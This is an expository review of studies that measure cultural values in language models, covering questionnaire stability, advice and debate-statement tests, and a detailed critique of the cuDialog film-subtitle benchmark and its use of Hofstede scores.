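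The steering test measured whether prompts could make the models answer like people from each of the 15 countries. With an instruction describing a person from the country, the average distance between models and people was 6.14 times the distance between the countries' populations. A prompt containing worked examples, which a program had optimised on half of the data, reduced this ratio to 1.94. Even then, a population's answers were closer on average to those of people from another country than to those of a model imitating it. Part of the gap may come from comparing a model's single answers with national averages.

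In a final experiment, Khan and colleagues revisited the finding of Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. GPT-4o again ranked the countries when it had to choose a side. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among eleven countries. The format without a neutral option forced GPT-4o to show a preference, but always choosing the neutral option could be a trained way of avoiding a sensitive question, so we can't tell from this experiment which format reveals how the model would act.

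### Relaxing the multiple-choice format

In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) let five models answer in their own words. They told the models to answer as a 52-year-old, university-educated married man from Berlin, Dhaka or New York. The models answered the map's ten questions in multiple-choice form and with the scale reversed. They also commented on statements such as "Abortion is always justifiable", first when told to take a clear stance and then when invited to speak freely. GPT-4o matched the free answers to survey options, with 95.7 percent accuracy in a manual check of 200 answers.

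The table gives the scores for Germany with English prompts. A score of 100 means perfect agreement with the survey, and answers close to the survey's get partial credit.

| Model | Multiple choice | Scale reversed | Clear stance | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.4 | 74.7 | 62.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o | 75.0 | 75.2 | 59.8 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 | 68.9 | 74.7 | 58.7 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 64.4 | 59.8 | 75.0 |
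| Mistral Large 2 | 55.6 | 65.6 | 62.0 | 68.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 32 points higher than Llama 3.3 on multiple choice, but the two were level when they answered freely. Reversing the scale could also change a single answer considerably. Answering as a German man, GPT-4o rated the importance of God at 6 out of 10. When the scale was reversed so that 10 meant "not at all important", it answered 8, which is 3 on the original scale.

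Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match cultures better when they can answer freely. With English prompts, one of the two open formats gave the best score in 10 of 15 combinations of model and country, but chance alone would produce seven or eight because half of the formats were open. The open formats also changed the task, since models reacted to an extreme statement instead of choosing a point on a scale. The Bengali results can't settle the question because three of each model's four scores are the same as its English scores shifted by one column, which looks like a copying error.

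Free answers did reveal evasions that multiple choice had hidden. Between 4.75 and 7 percent of the open answers for Germany and the United States, mostly those about God and abortion, took no position that GPT-4o could classify. For example, the models called faith a private matter or left abortion to the woman concerned. This is evidence from larger models for Nguyen and Ahmad's point about sensitive questions. Kabir and colleagues found no evasions when the models answered as people from Bangladesh or the Philippines, and they interpret the evasions as an accurate reflection of secular, individualistic societies. But the models may instead be evasive by default, and stop when they play someone from a country they associate with religion.

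### What survives the checks

The broad Western lean is more stable under these checks than any model's exact position. Mistral-7B would still be in the self-expression half of the map even if its entire 2.41-unit shift had been towards survival values. The models from Chinese developers fell in the same half as the American ones. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore suspect that the lean comes more from how researchers administer the questionnaire than from training data. Their evidence on the cause is limited because they asked everything in English, and AceGPT-7B, the model built for Arabic speakers, has no position on the map that could count for or against the training-data explanation.

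Khan and colleagues likewise say that their results don't make cultural evaluation fundamentally invalid, and that stability may hold in narrower circumstances. Comparisons between models may be more stable than the scores. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 224 short scenarios based on the map's two axes, each with two defensible options. The models answered in four roles, and chose the secular or self-expressive option 57 percent of the time when acting for a user and 80 percent when judging someone else's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still ranked first or second on both axes in every role. Models in the middle of the ranking moved much more between roles, and one went from 19th to 4th. The average rank correlation between roles was 0.65 on the self-expression axis but only 0.35 on the secular one.

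Even the stable ranks could be a result of option order. Didenko and colleagues never changed the order of the options in the main test, and the secular or self-expressive option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios that they could classify automatically. A model that tended to pick the second option would therefore have received a high and very stable score.

Questionnaires for people guard against response habits, such as a tendency to agree, by including statements with opposite meanings. Someone who agrees that they enjoy parties should disagree that they avoid them. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) applied this check to 56 models and attributed most of their apparent consistency to response habits. According to a summary by Didenko and colleagues, people's scores on the two kinds of statement correlated negatively,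 as they should, at between −0.69 and −0.82. The models tended to agree with both kinds, and their scores correlated at between 0.61 and 0.81.

Accurate averages can be misleading too. People's answers to different questions are correlated. For example, those who want a larger role for religion may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared these correlation patterns. The Mistral model whose average answers were so close to Americans' had a pattern 1.62 units from theirs, while no two of the human populations were more than 0.95 apart.

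### A procedure for testing stability

These studies suggest the following steps for anyone who wants to publish a model's cultural score:

1. Fix the protocol in advance. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the questions, prompts and analysis before collecting any answers, so that nobody can pick the format with the most striking result.
2. Keep the survey's original wording, even if some models refuse to answer. Report any reworded version as a separate test.
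3. Vary the tone and the seed, and reverse the options in half of the runs. Libovický advises taking dozens of samples.
4. Report refusals for each model and question, and don't replace them with a neutral value.
5. Give an interval with every score. One way is to recalculate the score many times from random selections of the prompts and seeds, then report the range that contains 95 percent of the results.
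6. Drop questions with a noise-to-signal ratio above 1, as Nguyen and Ahmad recommend. In their data this removes a median of four questions per model, and more than half of the questions for three models. Since the map needs all ten, researchers should then drop the same questions for every model and compare the remaining answers one question at a time.

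## Testing values in advice, debate statements and concrete situations

Even a stable questionnaire score may not predict what a model does when someone asks for help. A model could rate respect for authority as unimportant in every run and still advise an employee not to contradict the boss. Researchers have tested for such gaps by replacing questionnaire items with concrete choices, requests for advice and debate statements. They then have to score each reply on a dimension, which introduces its own errors.

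### Either-or choices

For *CDEval*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write 2,953 questions about family, work, education and four other areas of life, then checked the questions by hand. Each question has two options, one for each end of a Hofstede dimension. The 17 models they tested are now obsolete, but later studies face the same scoring problems.

Each model answered every question in three styles, with the options in both orders. Its score is the weighted share of answers at one chosen end of the dimension. Suppose a model picks the hierarchical option in 20 percent of its answers in a style with a weight of 0.7, and in 50 percent of its answers in the other styles, which together have a weight of 0.3. Its power distance score is

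0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.29

Wang and colleagues gave more weight to styles in which reversing the options changed fewer answers. For GPT-4, the weight was 0.71 when it had to answer A or B, but only 0.15 when it had to repeat its chosen option. By their formula, reversing the options changed GPT-4's choice on about 1,600 more questions in the second style than in the first, a difference of more than half the dataset.

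GPT-4's choices also depended on the subject. It chose the option with higher uncertainty avoidance on 27 percent of family questions and 59 percent of wellness questions. It chose the individualist option on 44 percent of work questions and 62 percent of lifestyle questions. The subject mattered far more than the choice between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, whose overall uncertainty avoidance scores differed by only 3 percentage points.

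Wang and colleagues divided the published country scores by 100 and compared them with the models' scores. All the models, including the Chinese ones, were closer to the average for rich Western countries than to the average for the other countries. But the two scales aren't equivalent. If GPT-4 had written milder hierarchical options, the models would probably have chosen them more often, and their scores would have moved towards China's without any change in the models.

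Finally, Wang and colleagues removed the options from 60 questions and let GPT-4 answer freely. Five-sixths of its answers presented both sides and favored neither. When GPT-4 didn't have to pick a side, it usually didn't express the preferences that the either-or format had recorded. The same happened when Khan and colleagues added a neutral option.

### Requests for advice

Advice is closer than survey answers to what users ask for. *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2024) asked models for advice on matters related to five of Hofstede's dimensions, using 36 pairs of countries and languages. People wrote some of the requests and models wrote the others, and scoring was partly automatic and partly manual. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) summarises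 the study as finding that the models could tell opposing values apart but didn't apply them consistently in their advice, even when the prompt specified a country.

A more recent test, in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), includes a version of the boss question. Jeripity Venkata presented ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. Two other models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and their ratings correlated at 0.575. Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a World Values Survey figure for the user's country from the ratings. The average difference was +0.76, which would mean the advice was more individualist than the values of the people it was for.

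However, the survey figures are doubtful. Jeripity Venkata uses question 75 for attitudes to women's careers and question 31 for obedience, but *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same wave of the survey, lists question 75 under education and question 31 under gender. Japan also scores exactly 5 for both divorce and religion, which on a fixed scale would require every Japanese respondent to have chosen the most extreme answer. The reported gaps between advice and local values are therefore weak evidence.

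Adding the country figures back recovers the advice ratings, which don't depend on the survey. They average about 4.3 for a wife whose husband wants her to give up her career, and about 3.1 for an employee who is certain that a manager is wrong. The same models gave individualist advice about marriage but nearly balanced advice about work, so a single individualism score would describe neither well. The work dilemma also states that open objections are seen as disrespectful in that workplace, so cautious advice may reflect that fact rather than a general respect for hierarchy.

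Adding a sentence such as "I am from India" to the English prompts made the advice more collectivist on average. The change was clear for Gemini and GPT-5.4 but within the margin of error for Claude, and the comparison uses only ten replies per model to prompts that named no country. Translating prompts that already named the country into the national language changed the average rating by less than 0.15 points for each model. Claude's advice became slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist.

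Researchers can also offer several acceptable answers and see which one a model picks. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose between answers that suited different cultures, and the median model chose Nordic-style advice about twice as often as chance would predict. The models' explanations didn't always fit that style, and GPT-4.1 cited loyalty to the family or team in 54.7 percent of its explanations. Scoring a model by its choices could therefore match it to a different culture than scoring it by its reasons.

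### Debate statements from Kialo

To test models on statements that people argue about, Negru and colleagues collected 1,534 debates from Kialo, an online debating platform, and kept the 776 with at least three user votes. Two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese models (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) then judged whether each statement was relevant to each Hofstede dimension. Each model voted once in English and once in Chinese, and a statement needed four of the eight votes to be kept. This left 281 statements, some of which counted towards several dimensions. Individualism had 116 and long-term orientation only 24.

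The same models then scored what agreement with each statement implies, from −2 to +2 with no zero, and Negru and colleagues took the median of these scores. For example, "Organ donation should be mandatory" has a score of −2 for individualism, so a model gets −2 for agreeing with it and +2 for disagreeing. A model's score on a dimension is its average over the relevant statements.

Four annotators checked a sample of 56 statements and confirmed 94.65 percent of the relevance labels. They didn't look at rejected statements, so the check can't show how many relevant ones the models missed. They agreed less on the scores, with an average difference between two annotators that ranged from 0.50 points for long-term orientation to 1.20 for individualism. Two scores on the same side of zero can differ by at most 1 point, so an average of 1.20 means the annotators sometimes disagreed about which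 end of the dimension a statement supports. The annotators' median scores differed less from the models' medians, by 0.33 to 0.59 points on average.

In the main test, the four models listed arguments for and against each statement and then agreed or disagreed with it. The American models answered in English and the Chinese ones in Chinese. Negru and colleagues report that the two groups of models differed in the same direction as the populations of their countries on all six dimensions. They conclude that models reflect the values of the country where they were developed.

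But for this comparison, they kept only the statements on which the two groups gave different answers, then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 100. Dropping the other statements makes the difference between the groups' averages larger. Suppose, for example, that there are 60 statements about power distance, each scored +1 or −1, and the groups give the same answer to 50 of them. On the other ten, the Chinese models take the more hierarchical side six times and the American models four times. The groups' averages differ by 0.07 points over all 60 statements, but by 0.4 over those ten.

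Filtering the 60 statements down to 10 multiplies the difference by 60/10, or six. This can't reverse the difference, but it can make a tiny one look substantial. Filtering also removes every statement on which the models agree, so the results no longer show the positions they share. If the rescaling used the lowest and highest scores in the data as its end points, it stretched the difference further.

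Negru and colleagues also published each model's averages over all the statements, so readers can repeat the comparison without the filter. The table shows the two Chinese models' average minus the two American models' average, on the original scale from −2 to +2.

| Dimension | China's published score, compared with the US | Chinese minus American models, own languages | Chinese minus American models, all in English |
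|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Higher | +0.08 | +0.17 |
| Individualism | Lower | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| Masculinity | Higher | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Lower | about 0 | −0.13 |
| Long-term orientation | Higher | +0.23 | 0.00 |
| Indulgence | Lower | −0.14 | −0.16 |

In each language condition, five of the six differences are in the expected direction and the sixth is practically zero. If every direction were a coin toss, five or more would match about 11 percent of the time, so this is only weak evidence of a national pattern. The differences are also small. Converted to a 100-point scale, the difference in power distance is about 2 points when the models answer in their own languages, while the published gap between the countries is 40. The difference of 0.23 on long-term orientation is fragile, since changing one answer to a statement scored 2 moves a model's average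 by about 0.17.

On every dimension, the two American models differed from each other by more than the two national groups did. On long-term orientation, for example, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 were 0.91 points apart. The Chinese models also differed considerably. Negru and colleagues note that Qwen followed the Chinese pattern, while DeepSeek departed from it on power distance, masculinity and indulgence. They suggest that Qwen may reflect Confucian respect for hierarchy and DeepSeek may reflect socialist equality, which are both part of Chinese culture. But if high and low power distance both count as Chinese, the test can't show that a model is not Chinese. They also suggest that DeepSeek's developers had international users in mind, which is easier to test.

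In the unfiltered averages, all four models leaned towards equality and individualism in both languages. The filter hides this shared lean because it keeps only the disagreements. The lean also helps to reconcile this study with the questionnaire results, in which DeepSeek's models were closer to the United States than to China and Qwen's fell in the self-expression half of the cultural map. Chinese models may be slightly less Western than American ones and still be far from the published Chinese scores.

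### What people say in concrete situations

A mismatch between a model's questionnaire answers and its advice would be less surprising if people showed it too. Yao and colleagues could check this because more than 700 people completed their Schwartz and Hofstede questionnaires and also answered questions about concrete situations. Their dataset, Re³Culture, covers over 150 people each from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They screened participants for long-standing ties to the community and sampled across age, gender, region and ethnicity.

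The participants chose these situated questions from a pool that Yao and colleagues had assembled from chatbot conversations and earlier datasets. A participant could use a question only after rating it at least 4 on each of cultural importance, distinctiveness and realism. For each question, they ranked the values that mattered, wrote an answer and listed responses to avoid. They did this from their own perspective and from the one they believed their community held. The dataset has answers to more than 6,000 situated questions, as well as over 20,000 short principles about how people should behave.

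The four communities differed somewhat in which situations they found revealing. Singaporeans chose questions about religion 2.07 percentage points more often than the four-community average, and Chinese participants chose questions about family 1.27 points more often. A test that uses the same situations everywhere may leave out some that matter to one community.

Yao and colleagues then tested whether a person's Schwartz profile predicts which values they put first in a specific situation. Suppose a woman rates self-direction above conformity on the questionnaire but ranks conformity first when answering a question about her parents' wishes. Her profile would predict the order of that pair incorrectly. Across all pairs, the profiles predicted the order correctly about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A person's own profile predicted better than those of people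 with dissimilar values, so the questionnaire gave some information about how people ranked values in specific situations, but very little.

The 53 percent figure may understate the true link. The questionnaire has only about two items for each of ten values, and a language model matched participants' chosen values to Schwartz's categories, so both measures contain errors. The participants also chose culturally sensitive situations, which are probably harder to predict than everyday ones. The test did not use the Hofstede questionnaire, which isn't designed to describe individuals.

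The priorities also changed with the topic. Averaged over the four communities, conformity had more weight than self-direction in questions about law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but self-direction had far more weight in questions about personal life choices (0.361 against 0.115). GPT-4's scores in CDEval similarly varied by area of life, so such variation is not necessarily a fault in a model.

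Re³Culture also shows a weakness in scoring values from agreement, which is the method the Kialo study uses. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. Scoring only their agreement would assign them the same values, even though the Singaporean was concerned with accuracy and the Chinese participant wanted to protect public safety and social order.

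Longer written answers usually showed which values were involved but were less informative about which one the participant had ranked highest. A language model judged 95.3 percent of participants' answers consistent with the values they had ranked. When Yao and colleagues swapped the two highest-ranked values, the model still judged 84.5 percent consistent.

Users' preferences between chatbot replies are an even less direct signal. Yao and colleagues examined how users in PRISM, an earlier dataset, explained their preferences in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4 percent of the explanations mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness.

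### Models in the role of participants

When Yao and colleagues had models play members of these communities, the models' answers varied less than the participants' answers, even when the prompt included demographic details. A random sample of real participants represented the whole community better than the models did.

This flattening removes differences nearly as large as those between countries. On the Schwartz questionnaire, demographic groups within a community differed by 0.306 on average, compared with 0.354 between communities. The models were also closer to adults aged 18 to 44 than to older people, and in Singapore they matched Chinese, Indian and Malay participants better than they matched smaller groups such as Eurasians.

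In nearly all the communities, the simulated answers were closer to what participants believed their community valued than to what the participants themselves valued. The models may therefore have learned a culture's reputation better than its members' opinions. People can be wrong about what others in their community think, as the landlords were when they underestimated one another's tolerance, and a model that repeats their beliefs would repeat the error.

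### Whether language effects follow people's values

If a model learned the values of a language's speakers along with the language, its writing about a political topic should vary between languages in the same way as its survey answers. Amayuelas and colleagues tested this with 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request.

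They converted the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and trained a simple classifier to separate the passages in favour from those against. They then used the classifier to score each neutral passage from −1 (similar to the model's own case against) to +1 (similar to its case in favour). The average score is the model's neutral point for that topic and language.

The wording of the request mattered most. Differences between the passages written for the same model, language and topic accounted for 88 percent of the variation in scores. Of the remaining variation, language and its interactions explained 62 percent, while everything to do with the model explained 12 percent. Almost all of the language effect depended on the topic, so no language consistently made the models more favourable. The models shared much of the pattern, and the average of ten models predicted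 the eleventh model's scores with a mean correlation of 0.61.

To test whether the neutral points were linked to people's values, Amayuelas and colleagues used World Values Survey data from 66 countries. For each topic, they averaged the answers to the relevant questions, then combined the countries into language scores, weighting each country by its number of native speakers. They could do this for 11 of the 14 topics, and found no statistically significant correlation for any of them. But with only 16 languages, a topic needed a correlation of about 0.67 to be significant after correction for multiple tests, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

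The neutral point is also an imperfect measure for this purpose because it compares a model's neutral writing with the arguments the same model wrote for each side. If the model argued more forcefully for democracy in Arabic than in Japanese, the two neutral points could differ even if the neutral passages meant the same thing.

Translation could also explain some of the language effect, because replacing one word with a near-synonym, such as "about" with "regarding", moved the neutral point by 0.163. Changing the language moved it by 0.284, and changing the model moved it by 0.085. Liu and colleagues found that prompts in the national language brought models' survey answers somewhat closer to the population's. This test provides no evidence that the same happens in longer political texts.

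### What a dimension score says about conduct

Two studies directly compared models' stated values with their choices. One of them, *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), gave ten models and 47 people Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire and a set of realistic dilemmas. Stated values correlated with the values implied by choices at only 0.32 on average for the models and 0.41 for the people. The questionnaire therefore accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in the models' choices and 17 percent in the people's (the squares of the correlations).

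The ten models' choices also produced almost identical value profiles, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. Differences between models on a questionnaire can't predict much about their choices if the choices hardly differ. But the profiles are averages over 3,000 dilemmas, so two models could have the same profile and still give opposite advice on a particular dilemma.

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) seems more encouraging. It compared GPT-4o-mini's agreement with 56 values to the value-based actions it chose in scenarios set in 12 countries, and found that most gaps were small. But GPT-4o-mini agreed with most of the values, and when nearly all the answers are positive, the gaps can be small even if agreement and action are only weakly correlated. Some of the larger gaps concerned being independent and choosing one's own goals, which are close to individualism.

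A dimension score summarizes how a model answers abstract questions and is at best a weak indication of what it will advise. An employer can't tell from a low power distance score whether a chatbot will recommend contradicting the boss in a meeting. To find out, the employer would have to ask for that advice in many wordings, with and without naming the user's country, and have people who know the workplace judge the replies. A score averaged over many such requests could describe the model's general tendency in workplace advice, but applying it to family or health would require a separate test.

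Some researchers are replacing the questionnaire with samples of ordinary writing. *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* identifies values such as duty, independence and personal ambition in texts, and compares how often they appear in people's writing and in models' responses. In tests with 12 models and four cultures, this method predicted the models' behaviour on culture-related tasks more accurately than existing methods.

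## Labelling dialogues with country scores: the cuDialog benchmark

Researchers can attach a country's survey scores to existing conversations from that country and train a model on both, instead of looking for values in the text. Cao, Chen and Hershcovich (2024) did this with film subtitles in *Bridging Cultural Nuances in Dialogue Agents through Cultural Value Surveys*. They present the resulting dataset, cuDialog, as the first dialogue benchmark of its kind. Yong Cao had also led the 2023 study that gave ChatGPT Hofstede's questionnaire, and the poor match between ChatGPT's answers and human ones was one reason for building the dataset.

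The cuDialog experiments used models such as BERT, T5 and mBART, which date from about 2018 to 2021, so the results are out of date. The study still matters because later work also gives models Hofstede's scores, and it's unclear whether a model that receives a country's six scores learns anything about values or just how to tell countries apart.

### Eight lines and six numbers

The dialogues come from OpenSubtitles 2018, a public collection of film and television subtitles. Cao and colleagues chose five genres (action, comedy, drama, romance and crime) and the 13 countries with the most films: the United States, Britain, France, Japan, Germany, Canada, Italy, South Korea, India, Spain, Australia, China and Sweden. They took 923 films per genre and cut the subtitles into eight-line extracts. A model is given the first five lines as context and has to predict the last three. Each genre has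 about 137,000 to 173,000 extracts. No film contributes to both the training set and the test set, so a model can't succeed by memorizing a particular film.

All the subtitles are in English, including those of Japanese and Italian films. In a trial with subtitles in several languages, a model's internal representations of the extracts grouped by language, which would have hidden any cultural differences. The representations of English subtitles were harder to separate.

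Each extract is labelled with the film's country and that country's six Hofstede scores. In one extract from a German romance, a speaker describes a gagged man on his way to be burned, then breaks off and apologises. The listener asks whether details of an execution during the Inquisition will follow. The extract is labelled Germany, with scores of 35 for power distance, 67 for individualism, 66 for masculinity, 65 for uncertainty avoidance, 83 for long-term orientation and 40 for indulgence. Nobody rated the conversation itself on these dimensions. Every extract from a German film gets the same six scores, regardless of what its characters say or how they treat their bosses.

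Cao and colleagues write that the scores come from 117,000 matched employees, which can be true only of the dimensions based on the IBM survey. Asseri and Asseri warn that the published scores combine unmatched samples, different periods and different versions of the survey. Cao and colleagues also used the old country table, so American and Japanese extracts have individualism labels of 91 and 46 instead of the revised 60 and 62. The column headings in the paper's appendix appear to swap masculinity and uncertainty avoidance, so they are worth checking before reusing the data.

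### Recognising the country

In the first task, a model reads all eight lines of an extract and names the film's country. Cao and colleagues measured success with F1, which combines precision (the share of extracts assigned to a country that come from it) and recall (the share of that country's extracts that the model finds). For Canadian comedies, BERT had a recall of 89 percent but a precision of only 66 percent, which gave it an F1 of 76.

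Averaged over the 13 countries, the four models tested scored between 75 and 88, depending on the model and genre, while guessing would give about 8. Comedy was the hardest genre and action the easiest. Cao and colleagues suggest that jokes lose their cultural character in translation, while films about crime reveal national differences such as gun laws.

The models found something in the text that differs between countries, but it can't have been only the values that Hofstede measured. The United States and Australia differ by no more than five points on any of the six dimensions, so a model that detected only those values would constantly confuse the two. But BERT scored 94 for each of them in action films.

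Names and places, such as a character called Giovanni or a mention of Sydney, indicate a likely country without revealing anyone's attitude to hierarchy. Slang, spelling and the subject of the film may also help identify the country.

Machine translation also leaves traces of the source language. Murauer, Tschuggnall and Specht (2021), in *On the Influence of Machine Translation on Language Origin Obfuscation*, translated sentences from nine languages into English, added original English sentences, and trained a program to identify the source language. On passages of 5 to 50 words, it was right 44 percent of the time with Microsoft's translations and 34 percent with Google's, compared with 10 percent for guessing. On texts of more than 1,000 words, its accuracy was above 99 percent. cuDialog's extracts average about 71 tokens (words or parts of words), so they are closer to the short passages,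 where translation is a useful but unreliable clue.

Murauer and colleagues used sequences of letters as evidence, so their program may have picked up names and topics along with the style of translation. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* similarly cites evidence that features based on meaning can introduce a bias towards particular topics. *Found in Translation* (2017) used grammar words such as "of" and "the" and patterns of parts of speech, which contain no names. It separated original from translated English with over 95 percent accuracy, though the passages were about 2,000 tokens long. Four of cuDialog's countries make films mainly in English, so knowing whether a subtitle is a translation narrows down the country. The dataset also mixes human and machine translations, which leave different patterns, according to *A Dataset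 for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026). If some countries have a larger share of machine translations, this would be another clue to the country.

The test set has more than 15,000 extracts per genre but only 104 films, or eight per country if the countries are equally represented. One film with unusually distinctive names could therefore noticeably change its country's score.

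### Predicting the six scores

In the second task, a model reads only the five lines of context and predicts the six scores. The multilingual model mBART did this well. Its predictions had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.88 with the published scores and a typical error of 10 to 12 points. The English-only models T5 and BART had correlations close to zero. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' original training and conclude that mBART can align with cultural values.

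However, with only 13 countries, there are only 13 possible sets of scores, which a model can memorise. Once it recognises that a dialogue comes from a German film, it can output 35, 67, 66, 65, 83 and 40 without having learned what the numbers measure. A model could also have memorised the scores if Cao and colleagues had given each country those of a different country.

A rough calculation shows how far recognition alone would go. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. Suppose a model names the right country in a share p of cases, spreads its errors evenly over the other 12 countries, and always outputs the published scores of the country it has named. With 13 equally common countries, the average squared difference between two different countries' scores is 26/12 times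 the variance, so

R² = 1 − (26/12)(1 − p)

In action films, BERT's average recall was 88.6 percent, which gives 1 − (26/12)(0.114), or about 0.75. The last column of the table shows the result of this calculation for each genre.

| Genre | Country F1 (BERT) | Rank correlation (mBART) | R² (mBART) | R² expected from naming the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 88.5 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
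| Comedy | 76.8 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Drama | 83.8 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Romance | 82.6 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Crime | 85.7 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

mBART did somewhat better than the calculation predicts, especially in comedy. This doesn't require any knowledge of values either. A model that is torn between two countries can reduce its squared error by predicting something in between, and taking an American film for an Australian one costs it almost nothing. The results are what one would expect from a model that recognises countries fairly well, though they don't rule out that it also learned something about values.

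T5 and BART probably failed because of a training problem. BERT, another English-only model, was the best at naming the country in most genres, so the English text contained plenty of information about the country. T5's R² was about −0.1, which is slightly worse than predicting the average every time.

Cao and colleagues also plotted a model's internal representations of extracts from five countries before and after this training. The representations overlapped before training and separated by country afterwards. They take this as a sign that the training injected implicit cultural features. But training a model to give different numbers for different countries should separate the representations even if the numbers are arbitrary.

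### Adding the scores to a dialogue model

The third task is to write the last three lines. mBART and mT5 have two parts: an encoder, which reads the context, and a decoder, which writes the reply. At each of its layers, the encoder represents the text as lists of numbers called hidden states. Cao and colleagues added the cultural scores as follows:

1. A model trained on the second task reads the context and predicts six scores.
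2. The program stretches these six numbers to match the length of the hidden states.
3. It attaches them to the hidden states at every layer.
4. The decoder writes the reply from the combined numbers.

The decoder therefore receives scores predicted from the same five lines that the encoder processes, not the published scores of the film's country. When it generates a reply, the model with cultural scores has no more information about the film than the model without them. Any benefit has to come from what the score predictor learned from the country labels in training, from the extra inputs themselves, or from differences between training runs.

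Cao and colleagues compared the replies with the original subtitles using BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences two texts share, from 0 to 100. Both versions of each model in the table were trained on cuDialog.

| Genre | mBART without scores | mBART with scores | mT5 without scores | mT5 with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 23.48 | 23.44 | 2.24 | 2.41 |
| Comedy | 2.60 | 8.90 | 2.27 | 2.68 |
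| Drama | 2.43 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.53 |
| Romance | 14.91 | 14.13 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| Crime | 12.11 | 12.95 | 2.14 | 2.36 |

The only large change is mBART's improvement in comedy, to a BLEU of 8.90, but this may reflect a comparison with a training run that went badly. Training on cuDialog without the country scores barely raised mBART's BLEU in comedy from 2.34, while in action it raised BLEU from 2.13 to 23.48. In comedy, that training also slightly lowered ROUGE-1 and BERTScore, two other measures of similarity to the original subtitles.

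Comedy was also the genre in which mBART's predicted scores were least accurate. If the scores had caused the improvement, one would expect a larger improvement in action, where the predictions were most accurate, but BLEU hardly changed there. Cao and colleagues point out that mBART predicted the scores better than mT5 and also gained more from them, but its larger gain is due to comedy alone. In the other four genres, the average gain was 0.07 points for mBART and 0.13 for mT5.

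They explain the fall in romance by saying that characters in romantic films often defy social norms, for example when lovers in Asian films disobey their parents. This is possible, but mBART predicted the six scores about as well in romance as in drama, and a change of 0.78 points in one training run may not need a cultural explanation.

An appendix reports t-tests and Anderson–Darling tests on mBART's results. Nearly all the differences were significant, including those in romance, where adding the country scores lowered BLEU, and in action, where BLEU changed by only 0.04 points. With thousands of extracts, even tiny differences can be significant. The t-test also treats extracts from the same film as independent and doesn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. The Anderson–Darling test normally checks whether data follow a particular distribution, so a significant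 result isn't evidence of an improvement.

The paper and its appendices leave out the most important comparison, which is with a model that received wrong, shuffled or random scores. Without it, the results can't show whether the values mattered or whether any set of numbers would have worked as well.

*Working Hard or Hardly Working* (Fisch, Guo and Barzilay, 2019) studied parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences, that had been given each language's typological features. It found that the features helped by sorting languages into rough groups with similar grammar, but that the parsers did not learn to use the features individually. Hofstede's scores could likewise help a dialogue model by grouping American, British, Canadian and Australian films together, even if the model learned nothing about individualism.

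### Matching a subtitle and giving a suitable reply

Even a reliable increase in BLEU wouldn't show that the replies had become more appropriate. BLEU rewards replies that share words with the subtitle, and screenwriters often make characters break norms for the sake of the story, particularly in comedy. Suppose a character in a Japanese film shouts at his boss in a meeting because he is about to resign. A model that wrote the outburst would score higher than one that wrote a polite, indirect objection, although the objection might suit most Japanese offices.

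The paper's example of a successful reply comes from an Italian film about the murder of the director Pier Paolo Pasolini. The context is about an unpunished crime and a plot to silence an opponent. In the original subtitle, the speaker denies having any truth to offer. The ordinary model generates an apology for not understanding, while the model with cultural scores generates a reply whose speaker claims to be a pacifist, not a communist, and won't talk about hatred in public. Cao and colleagues consider this second reply closer to the original in topic and attitude. It fits the political subject better, but it's hard to see which of Italy's six scores would lead to it, and one chosen example can't show a general effect.

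Cao and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They write that a sensible continuation can score badly because it differs from the only reference answer, and that mixing human and machine translations leaves artefacts, but they still expect cultural differences to be detectable. They also recognise that language and culture don't coincide, that countries are diverse, and that nobody has settled which norms a chatbot should follow. They assume a chatbot should meet the needs of most users, who come from many cultures. They describe the survey scores as a relatively soft intervention.

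Their reasons for the approach were partly practical. Dialogues with cultural labels were scarce, while film subtitles and Hofstede's scores were public and covered many countries. Films also contain disagreements, requests and apologies, which questionnaires don't record. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) used film plots to study GPT-4's view of social norms for a similar reason, but warned that Western editors may have written the English Wikipedia summaries it used. Translators may likewise adapt a film's dialogue to an English-speaking audience. There are good reasons to collect such data, but they don't justify treating a country's average scores as a description of each conversation.

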